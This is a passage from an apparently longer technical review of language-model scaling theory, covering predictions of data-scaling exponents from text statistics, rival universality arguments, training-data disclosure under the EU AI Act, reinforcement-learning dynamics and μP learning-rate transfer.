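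Extracting an exponent from the resulting losses is not straightforward, because models with long context windows are hard to train on very little text, and models with short windows stop improving once the usable context fills the window. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore took the lowest loss over all window lengths at each amount of text and fitted a power law to the first few of these points. The table gives 95% intervals for the fits and plus or minus one standard error for the prediction.

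| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from text statistics | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Fitted to the first 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Fitted to the first 8 points | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Fitted to the first 12 points | 0.149–0.175 | – |

The agreement is good, especially since earlier theories could not predict this exponent for natural text. For TinyStories, the fitted exponent falls as the fit includes larger datasets, and with 12 points it barely overlaps the prediction. This decline could be the expected effect of a limited context window.

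The evidence that the theory captures differences between corpora is weaker. The fitted exponents differ in the predicted direction, but there are only two corpora, and their predicted exponents are 1.6 standard errors apart.

### Putting the loss curves on top of each other

The theory also makes a prediction for each context length separately. Let $\mathcal L_n(P)$ be the loss on tokens that have exactly $n$ tokens before them. A longer context requires more text before it becomes useful, by a factor of $n^{2\beta}$, and allows a lower loss, by a factor of $n^{-\gamma}$. Apart from these two factors, all the curves should have the same shape:

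$$\mathcal L_n(P)=n^{-\gamma}\,\ell\big(P/n^{2\beta}\big)$$

For example, going from 4 to 16 tokens of context on TinyStories multiplies the required text by $4^{1.76}\approx11.5$ and the loss by $4^{-0.325}\approx0.64$. Multiplying the text amounts on the 4-token curve by 11.5 and the losses by 0.64 should therefore give the 16-token curve.

When Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the measured curves in this way, the curves fell approximately onto a single curve for both corpora. For TinyStories, the match became visibly worse when they moved $\beta$ outside its measured range or $\gamma$ outside 0.31–0.34. This tests the exponents more strictly than comparing one slope, because the same two exponents have to align many curves at once, but the quality of the match is judged by eye.

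They tested the assumption about $\delta$ on the same kind of curves. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, they used training sets at least ten times larger than the threshold, where almost all further improvement must come from better use of tokens that are already usable. The fitted values of $\delta$ were all above 0.185, as the theory requires. For each fit, they also had to estimate the final loss, and they chose the value that made the remaining curve straightest. Overestimating the final loss makes $\delta$ look too large, so the individual values are less certain than the overall pattern.

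### Are there really no free parameters?

Cagnetta and colleagues say their prediction has no free parameters, which is true of the formula because they adjust nothing in it to fit the learning curve. But measuring $\gamma$ and $\beta$ involves several choices, and one of the two measurements relies on trained models.

The entropy exponent and the scaling exponent both come from the losses of language models, but they measure different things, so predicting one from the other is not circular. The entropy exponent describes how the loss of a model trained on the largest dataset varies with context length, and the scaling exponent describes how the loss varies with dataset size. The theory connects them through $\beta$, which comes from counts alone.

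The objection would still be serious if $\gamma$ were a property of GPT-2-style transformers instead of the text. To check this, Cagnetta and colleagues repeated the measurement on TinyStories with LLaMA-style transformers, the recurrent architecture Mamba, and infini-gram, which looks up matching token sequences in the training text. The limiting curves agreed. An earlier estimate that used file compression instead of a neural network gave a somewhat lower exponent of 0.23, but it was for characters, mostly in news articles.

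This mostly answers the circularity objection for TinyStories. For WikiText, the comparison shown covers only the two GPT-2 variants, which are much more alike. In practice, someone still has to train at least one good model on the corpus before making the prediction.

The WikiText measurements also depend more on the choice of range. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted $\gamma$ to the first three points of the entropy curve, the only ones that had clearly converged, and used four points to estimate its error. The correlations follow a broken power law. They fitted $\beta$ to six distances between 1 and 32 tokens because they inferred that the usable context in their experiments stayed within this range, as the learning curves hardly bend for contexts longer than 32 tokens. The choice is reasonable, but the text statistics alone did not determine which $\beta$ to use.

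The LLaMA-style models' curves on TinyStories line up best with $\beta\approx0.65$, well below the measured 0.88. With that value, the formula would predict a scaling exponent of 0.25, but the models' overall loss is compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

The theory describes the loss above the entropy floor $H_\infty$, but the fits for $\gamma$ and the learning curves both use the total loss. This does not undermine the comparison between them, since the two slopes differ by a factor of $2\beta$ with or without a floor, as long as the loss at $P$ tokens is close to $H_{n^*(P)}$. A floor does affect how to interpret the exponent. If half of the loss were irreducible, an exponent of 0.14 for the total loss would correspond to 0.28 for the reducible part. A large floor should also make the curve flatten as the data grow, and the WikiText fits show no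 sign of this in the tested range.

### When correlations are a poor guide

The derivation assumes that a model can use an earlier token if and only if its correlation with the later token is detectable. Neither direction holds in general. In the earlier two-word corpus whose pair counts all matched chance, $C(n)$ is zero at every distance, so the derivation implies that no amount of text would make the context usable. A transformer can still learn the rule from combinations of tokens. Convolutional networks also learned the random hierarchy model from less text than pair correlations would suggest, by comparing hidden symbols instead of visible ones. Cagnetta and colleagues mention this case and suggest that some undiscovered architecture might have a larger exponent on natural language too.

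Conversely, tokens can be correlated over long distances without helping much to predict each other. Scheibner and colleagues found small but significant correlations between characters at large separations. If correlations fade very slowly, $\beta$ is small and the formula predicts an implausibly fast decline in the loss. For example, $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.3$ would give a scaling exponent of 1.5, far above the fitted values for TinyStories and WikiText.

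Many distant correlations probably reflect the subject or style of the whole document, which a model can already infer from nearer tokens. If $\beta$ is small enough, $\gamma/(2\beta)$ exceeds $\delta$. The exponent is the smaller of the two, so it equals $\delta$, which the theory does not derive from text.

### Longer contexts

The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, although some models had windows of 512. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the theory at the scale of a few sentences. Whether it holds over longer distances depends partly on whether the entropy continues to decline with the same exponent.

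Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, measured this decline in documents of up to about 131,000 tokens. They avoided the unknown floor by looking at how much the loss falls when the context doubles from $C$ to $2C$. If Hilberg's hypothesis holds in its general form, $H_\infty$ cancels and the gain is

$$H_C-H_{2C}=(1-2^{-\gamma})\,K\,C^{-\gamma}$$

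where $K$ is a constant. With $\gamma=0.3$, each doubling of the context should bring 81% of the gain from the previous one.

They used four base models from the Qwen3.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 500 documents from a collection of historical books and 500 from a collection of scientific papers. The gain shrank approximately as a power law over three orders of magnitude, without a plateau. The exponents were between 0.27 and 0.38, close to the values for TinyStories and WikiText. This result supports the assumption about entropy far beyond the range that Cagnetta and colleagues could test, but it provides no evidence about $\beta$ or how the loss depends on training data.

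However, the exponent still depended on the model used to measure it. For books, it was 0.29 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.36 with the 70-billion-parameter one. Since the prediction is proportional to $\gamma$, this difference alone would change the predicted scaling exponent by about a quarter. A second method, based on the information that adjacent passages share, gave values about 0.06 higher throughout.

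The power law also failed for formal text. In collections of Python and Rust code, the gain from doubling the context stayed flat up to about 1,000 bytes before it declined. In proofs written in the Lean programming language, the gain peaked at a few hundred bytes. No single $\gamma$ describes such text, so the formula cannot predict a single exponent for it. Even ordinary English may deviate from the power law at short range. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, which fits a theory of grammars to the curves of Scheibner and colleagues, notes that the initial decline for the Qwen and Llama models appears faster than a power law.

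### Does the text determine the exponent at all?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, dispute the central idea that the data determine the exponent. They argue that the exponents of current language models are fixed by general features of the architecture and training, and that the data mainly affect the coefficients in front of the power laws. Their formula for the loss is

$$L=L_\infty+a_1\,\tau^{-1/3}+a_2\,m^{-1}+a_3\,\ell^{-1}$$

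where $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the coefficients, $m$ is the width of the model, $\ell$ its number of layers, and $\tau$ the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. The width term is the $1/m$ law from superposition. The exponent of 1/3 comes from the softmax. When the correct next-token distribution is sharply peaked, the gradients shrink as a power law while the model approaches it, whatever the details of the data. In training that uses each token once, more data means more steps, so the loss should also fall roughly as the cube root of the amount of data.

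They cite several sets of models in support. When they let the exponent vary, fits to four Pythia models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. For the Chinchilla models, the original paper reported a data exponent of 0.28, and a later replication found 0.37. Most of their other fits fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients, which is a weaker test.

Both sides use the physics term "universality" for different systems sharing the same exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues expect many deep architectures to share an exponent on a given corpus, but they expect that exponent to change with the corpus. Liu and Gore expect it to be the same across corpora too.

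The values of 0.14 to 0.19 are lower than 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories might describe different stages of training. Early on, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, the exponent would depend on the data. Later, when the predictions are sharper, the softmax would set it to 1/3. The experiments on TinyStories show no sign of such a change, since the fitted exponent falls slightly as the amount of text grows, but they may not reach the later stage.

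The two sides also measured different things. Cagnetta and colleagues allowed many passes through each dataset and tuned the number of passes, so that the amount of distinct text would be the bottleneck. The Pythia and Chinchilla results come from large datasets, where Liu and Gore argue that the number of training steps is the bottleneck. Liu and Gore also subtracted a fitted floor, which makes the exponent larger. Both sides could therefore be right about their own experiments. To separate the explanations, one could train the same model on corpora with very different values of $\gamma/(2\beta)$, once with repeated passes and once with a single pass, treating the floor the same way each time.

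### How much has the theory predicted?

Cagnetta and colleagues describe their theory as the first to quantitatively predict data-scaling exponents for modern language models trained on natural language. Simon and colleagues, writing in April 2026, cite it as recent progress but state that no framework can yet robustly predict exponents in advance across realistic settings.

The two statements are compatible because they rest on different standards. The theory's predictions succeeded for two fairly small corpora and a few closely related architectures. Simon and colleagues want a method that works across realistic datasets, architectures and optimizers, and also covers the exponents for model size and compute, which this theory does not predict. They add that the observed exponents do not appear to be simple fractions, another point on which they disagree with Liu and Gore.

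According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), mathematicians have proved scaling laws for linear regression, random-feature models and, recently, some shallow networks that learn features, but not for transformers or attention. The derivation of $\gamma/(2\beta)$ is a scaling argument of the kind common in physics, and it does not prove that gradient descent finds a correlation as soon as there is enough data to detect it.

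No independent group seems to have repeated the full comparison between text statistics and learning curves, although Cagnetta and colleagues have published their code. Lufkin and colleagues tested one of the theory's assumptions, and Liu and Gore compared its predictions with existing models.

### Why an exponent says little about representations

An exponent describes how fast the average loss falls, not which computations reduce it. The GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models encode positions differently and have different internal layers, but their losses on TinyStories are compatible with the same exponent. Knowing that exponent would not help distinguish the models or show how either represents a character in a story.

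The formula $\gamma/(2\beta)$ does not contain the weights, so it is not an exact loss expression and cannot be minimized to derive a word's vector. The derivation also discards almost all the information in the counts. Word embedding theory uses every entry of the normalized co-occurrence matrix, so it can predict that the vectors for the months form a circle. The scaling exponent depends on the 67 million covariances at each distance only through how fast their largest singular value shrinks with distance. A corpus of recipes and a corpus of court judgments could have the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and the theory would then predict the same exponent for both, even though models trained on them would have to represent different things.

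## What testing these results on frontier models would require

Researchers could run the tests described so far because they had trained the models themselves or the developers had published the weights. Most frontier models are closed, so an outsider can send prompts and read the answers but can't record the model's activations, count the words in its training corpus or retrain it on half of that corpus. Different predictions require different kinds of access.

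| Prediction | Needed from the text | Needed from the model |
|---|---|---|
| The months form a circle | Pair counts | Activations for a few dozen prompts |
| Stronger eigenmodes appear earlier | Pair counts | Checkpoints from early in training |
| The data-scaling exponent is $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | Covariances at each distance, conditional entropies | Models trained on several amounts of the same text |
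| The loss falls as $1/m$ with width | A sample on which to measure the loss | Losses of models with several widths |
| Activations represent belief states | Hidden states and their probabilities | Activations |

A public corpus can only partly replace the text a model was trained on. Cagnetta and colleagues note that a model's loss on some other corpus need not converge to the entropy of its training text. If a predicted exponent turned out wrong, the error could come from either the theory or the corpus. Using a public corpus is less risky for month names, since "January" probably appears near much the same words in any large collection of English text.

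Testing the data-scaling exponent also requires several training runs. If each training set is half the size of the next, training a model of fixed size on all of them costs less than twice as much as the largest run alone, but this is still extremely expensive for a frontier model. Checkpoints from a single run are cheaper, but their losses are usually too high because they were saved before the learning rate was lowered towards the end of training. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* by Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), several large projects now keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and can start the final reduction at any point. A short additional run from each checkpoint would then give comparable losses. But the theory concerns losses limited only by the amount of distinct text, and a run that uses most of its text only once doesn't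 meet this condition.

### What developers disclose about training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Late in 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, far less detailed than the law's official template requires. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and more summaries now exist.

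In the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), developers identify themselves and the model, then state the types of data and the overall size of the training set. Other sections cover the main kinds of sources, including the most heavily scraped web domains. The Commission calls it a "common minimal baseline". The template doesn't require word frequencies, pair counts or any other statistic from which one could derive a representation.

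Even the size is very approximate, because developers only have to choose a band. Maynard compared the summaries of eleven models on a personal blog, and six were in the band above 10 trillion text tokens and five in the band from 1 billion to 10 trillion. The top band has no upper limit and includes Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters. The band below it spans a factor of 10,000. With the exponent of 0.185 predicted for TinyStories, the reducible loss would be 5.5 times as high at the bottom of this band as at the top.

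OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its disclosures about the types and quantities of training data also apply to all later releases of the model. Researchers therefore can't use the summary to compare the training data of two releases.

The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin (AIAL) has assessed how well developers comply. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an overview of 80 summaries, describes much of the information as vague or incomplete.

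Better compliance would help copyright holders and regulators but would not make the theories testable. A developer could make them testable by publishing pair counts without releasing any documents, leaving out rare pairs that might reveal private text. These counts and a small set of activations would be enough to test the prediction about months.

### Fully open models and searchable corpora

Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. The weights were enough for researchers to record activations and find the circle of months in Gemma 2 2B, but they had to take the pair counts from Wikipedia. For its OLMo models, the Allen Institute for AI also publishes the training corpus, the code and intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can therefore count word pairs in the text the model was trained on and compare the predicted order of learning with the checkpoints. They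 can also remove the sentences that name two months, retrain a small version and see whether the circle still appears, which the experiment with altered counts could not show.

Counting the pairs takes far less computation than training. In a corpus of six trillion tokens, counting 32 neighbours for each token takes about $2\times10^{14}$ additions. Training a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the largest OLMo 3 model, on the same text takes about $10^{24}$ operations.

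For longer phrases, researchers can use infini-gram, which Cagnetta and colleagues used as one of their checks on the entropy exponent. It stores a list of all positions in a corpus, sorted by the text that follows each position. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so finding and counting them takes fewer than a hundred comparisons, even among five trillion tokens. The tokens that follow these occurrences give the corpus frequencies for that context, but most long contexts are still too rare to count. Calculating the covariances in the scaling theory requires going through the corpus, because they concern two tokens a fixed distance apart with any text between them, and looking up phrases doesn't give these directly.

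The fully open models are smaller and less capable than the best closed ones. If a prediction held equally well in open models of several sizes, we would have good reason to expect it to hold in a larger model with similar training, but that would still be an extrapolation.

### Reinforcement learning changes the distribution

After next-token training, developers of frontier models usually continue with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, and a program, a person or another model gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If $\rho(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model writes the complete answer $y$, and $r(x,y)$ the reward, training maximizes

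$$J(\theta)=\sum_x\rho(x)\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

In the next-token loss, the weights affect the model's predictions but not the probabilities $p(x,y)$ used for averaging. Here, the weights determine how often each answer occurs, so the distribution changes with every training step. The difference is clearest in the gradients:

$$-\nabla L=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\nabla\log q_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \nabla J=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

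A step of reinforcement learning is like a step of next-token training on answers the model has just generated, each weighted by its reward. After the step, the model generates slightly different answers.

A prompt with only two possible answers is simple enough to solve. Suppose that a single adjustable score $s$ determines the probability $\pi=1/(1+e^{-s})$ of the correct answer, which has reward 1, and that the wrong answer has reward 0. Then

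$$\frac{ds}{dt}=1-\pi\ \text{ (next-token training on the correct answer)},\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=\pi(1-\pi)\ \text{ (reinforcement learning)}$$

The additional factor $\pi$ is there because the model can only learn from correct answers that it writes itself.

| Initial probability of the correct answer | Time to reach 50% with next-token training | Time to reach 50% with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
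| 1% | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 |

When the initial probability is ten times lower, reinforcement learning takes more than nine times as long, but next-token training takes only 1.4 times as long. What a model learns from rewards in a given time therefore depends heavily on what it could already do, which depends on the text it had been trained on.

The initial model also appears in the solution when developers add a penalty for moving too far from it. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the initial model $\pi_0$, the best possible distribution is

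$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\lambda}}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, for example, a correct answer with an initial probability of 1% ends up with 99.6%. The formula is exact for a model flexible enough to represent any distribution. Developers have the initial model and the reward, so in principle they know every term, but the denominator sums over every possible answer and can't be computed in practice. If the model also uses tools, its answers depend on what a search engine or another program returns, and developers may not know the distribution of those results.

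These formulas describe the probabilities of answers, not the model's representations. The penalty doesn't determine the representations either, because two models can have nearly the same output distribution and very different representations, as Nielsen and colleagues proved. The derivations of word vectors, belief states and scaling exponents all average over a distribution that stays fixed during training, so none of them applies directly to reinforcement learning.

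Researchers can still test whether a representation survives reinforcement learning. They could measure the circle formed by a model's representations of the months before and after reinforcement learning, then compare the change with the effect of the same number of additional next-token training steps. The Allen Institute publishes OLMo 3 checkpoints from both stages, but outsiders don't have access to such checkpoints for closed models.

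### Longer contexts and larger corpora

The tests of the data-scaling theory covered usable contexts of a few tens of tokens, while modern models can process contexts of more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. Cagnetta and colleagues think the most pressing question is whether their theory remains plausible at that scale.

Extrapolating the usable context to frontier scale is uncertain because the result depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose 100 million tokens of training text make 30 tokens of context usable, roughly as in the WikiText experiments. With $\beta=0.94$, increasing the text to 10 trillion tokens makes the usable context $100{,}000^{1/1.88}\approx457$ times as long, or about 14,000 tokens. But this value of $\beta$ comes from distances of up to 32 tokens, and correlations in WikiText follow a different power law beyond that. If $\beta$ were 0.5 at longer distances, the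 same increase in text would make three million tokens usable. A 100,000-token window would therefore be much longer than the usable context in the first case and much shorter in the second.

The entropy exponent $\gamma$ is better supported, since Lufkin and colleagues tracked the decline in entropy up to about 131,000 tokens. But the predicted scaling exponent would be nearly twice as large with $\beta=0.5$ as with $\beta=0.94$, unless errors within the usable context became the bottleneck. Measuring correlations in a corpus of trillions of tokens would therefore be more useful than measuring entropy again.

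A corpus of ten trillion words would give, on average, 5,000 times as many observations of each pair as the Wikipedia text in the comparison with word2vec, so sampling noise would affect only very rare pairs. The strongest patterns also come from many words at once, such as all the seasonal words that support the circle of months, and there is no obvious reason for them to disappear in a larger collection of similar text. It is therefore reasonable to expect the circle in a frontier model that has completed only next-token training, but the pair counts are less likely to predict how strong it is, because a larger model can draw on more of the context.

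### A rule for learning rates that needs no model of text

One theoretical result has already been applied to models with billions of parameters, and its derivation doesn't use a description of text. It concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Training takes too long if the rate is too low and becomes unstable if it is too high. Trying many rates on a large model takes too much compute, so developers would like to find the best rate on a small one. This fails under the usual rules for setting starting weights and learning rates, because the best rate changes with the model's width. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues report that it changed about tenfold in a small image classifier as the width increased from 256 to 8,192. They instead use the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for how each layer's starting weights and learning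 rate should change with width.

Their simplest example is a linear network with one input, $n$ hidden units and one output, $f(x)=(V\cdot U)\,x$, where $U$ and $V$ are vectors of $n$ weights. Under the usual rules, the entries of $U$ start with variance 1 and those of $V$ with variance $1/n$. With a learning rate of 1, the first training step changes $V$ to $V+\theta U$ and $U$ to $U+\theta V$, where $\theta$ is a number that depends on the input, the correct answer and the loss. The output becomes

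$$\big(V\cdot U+\theta\,U\cdot U+\theta\,V\cdot V+\theta^2\,U\cdot V\big)\,x$$

$U\cdot U$ is a sum of $n$ squares that average 1, so it is about $n$, while $V\cdot V$ is about 1. If $\theta=0.01$ and $x=1$, the step changes the output by about 2.6 at a width of 256 and by about 82 at a width of 8,192.

Under μP, the entries of $V$ start with variance $1/n^2$, and the learning rates are $1/n$ for $V$ and $n$ for $U$. The two middle terms become $\frac{\theta}{n}U\cdot U\approx\theta$ and $\theta n\,V\cdot V\approx\theta$. The step now changes the output by about $2\theta$, or 0.02, at any large width.

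The data affect this calculation only through $\theta$. The derivation requires that $\theta$ not grow with the width, but the inputs can be text or images. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) explains the rules for transformers in a similar way. A hidden unit adds up $n$ inputs, so with Adam its learning rate has to fall as $1/n$. The embedding layer only looks up a vector for each token, so its learning rate can stay the same.

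Yang and colleagues tested the rules on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, using settings they found by searching on a model with about 40 million. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with the original settings. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the settings, because the two models also encoded positions differently and the μP model used higher numerical precision to avoid instabilities. The smaller experiments are more convincing. When the team copied the settings of a 13-million-parameter model to BERT without μP, training diverged. With μP, the larger BERT model reached a loss of 1.683, lower than the 1.731 reached with the published settings.

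μP replaces knowledge of the text with a cheap experiment. The rules determine how the learning rate should change with width, but not its value, which comes from training the small model on real text. Yang and colleagues warn that the settings may not carry over to different data or tasks. They also don't expect the rules to work for settings that control overfitting, such as dropout, because the best values depend on the amount of data.

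### Where the learning-rate rule falls short

Learning rate transfer has worked in practice beyond the cases where it has been proved. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths appeared in 2026 and covers only linear networks. Kalra and Barkeshli list three assumptions of the theory that fail in practice: the number of training steps stays fixed while the width goes to infinity, weight updates line up fully with the activations, and the dataset doesn't grow with the model.

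To find out why μP works anyway, they tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and the usual rules in transformers. Almost all of the benefit came from μP's higher learning rate for the embedding layer. With this change alone, the usual rules did about as well as μP. Token frequencies also matter most directly in the embedding layer, because a token's vector receives a gradient from the input only when the token occurs.

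Weight decay also affects whether learning rates transfer across widths. In standard AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay strength, so lowering $\eta$ for a wider model also weakens the decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that in LLaMA-style models with up to a billion parameters, learning rates transferred well only if the decay did not depend on $\eta$. Kalra and Barkeshli kept $\eta\lambda$ constant across widths, so the two findings are compatible.

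The μP rules have to be derived again for new architectures. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *GQA-μP* for grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share some of their weights. μP also covers changes in model size but does not directly cover larger amounts of data (*On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, 2026).

The strongest evidence against relying on μP for large models comes from Zhou and colleagues. They compared it with a purely empirical formula, in which the best learning rate is proportional to $N^{-0.22}D^{-0.35}$ for a model of size $N$ trained on $D$ tokens. Under this formula, training a model of the same size on ten times as many tokens lowers the best learning rate by 55%. They tested both methods on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models had 4 billion and 12 billion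 parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the model trained with the formula's learning rate did better than the μP model on tests of general knowledge in English and Chinese.

The rule for width may not have been at fault. The 4-billion-parameter model differed from the smaller model only in width, but Zhou and colleagues also had to use a separate rule to extrapolate the settings from about 200 billion tokens to 500 billion. For the larger model, they used rules for depth as well. They also found that separate learning rates for the embedding layer and other parts brought no noticeable improvement once the overall learning rate was well chosen. This does not necessarily contradict Kalra and Barkeshli, who tested how well settings carry over between widths, whereas Zhou and colleagues looked for improvements at a given size.

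### Does it help to need less from the data?

The results that have been applied to the largest models tend to require the least knowledge of the text. μP requires only that one number not grow with the width. The $1/m$ law holds for many feature frequencies and roughly fits open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Predicting the data-scaling exponent requires measuring two statistics of the text, and the tests used models with at most about a billion parameters. Computing belief states requires knowing the complete hidden process that generates the text.

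A plausible reason for this pattern is that each additional assumption about the text can fail. But it could also be that some tests require more computation than others. Liu and colleagues could test the $1/m$ law on published models, while Cagnetta and colleagues had to train a new model for each amount of text. The results also differ in how much they explain. According to Simon and colleagues, μP ensures that a very wide network's features change during training, but it does not determine which features the network learns.

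The prediction about months could help separate the two explanations. It requires detailed pair counts but only a few activations, so testing it on the largest fully open models would take very little compute. If it were as accurate there as in Gemma 2 2B, the compute needed for testing would better explain why other data-dependent results have not been extended to larger models.
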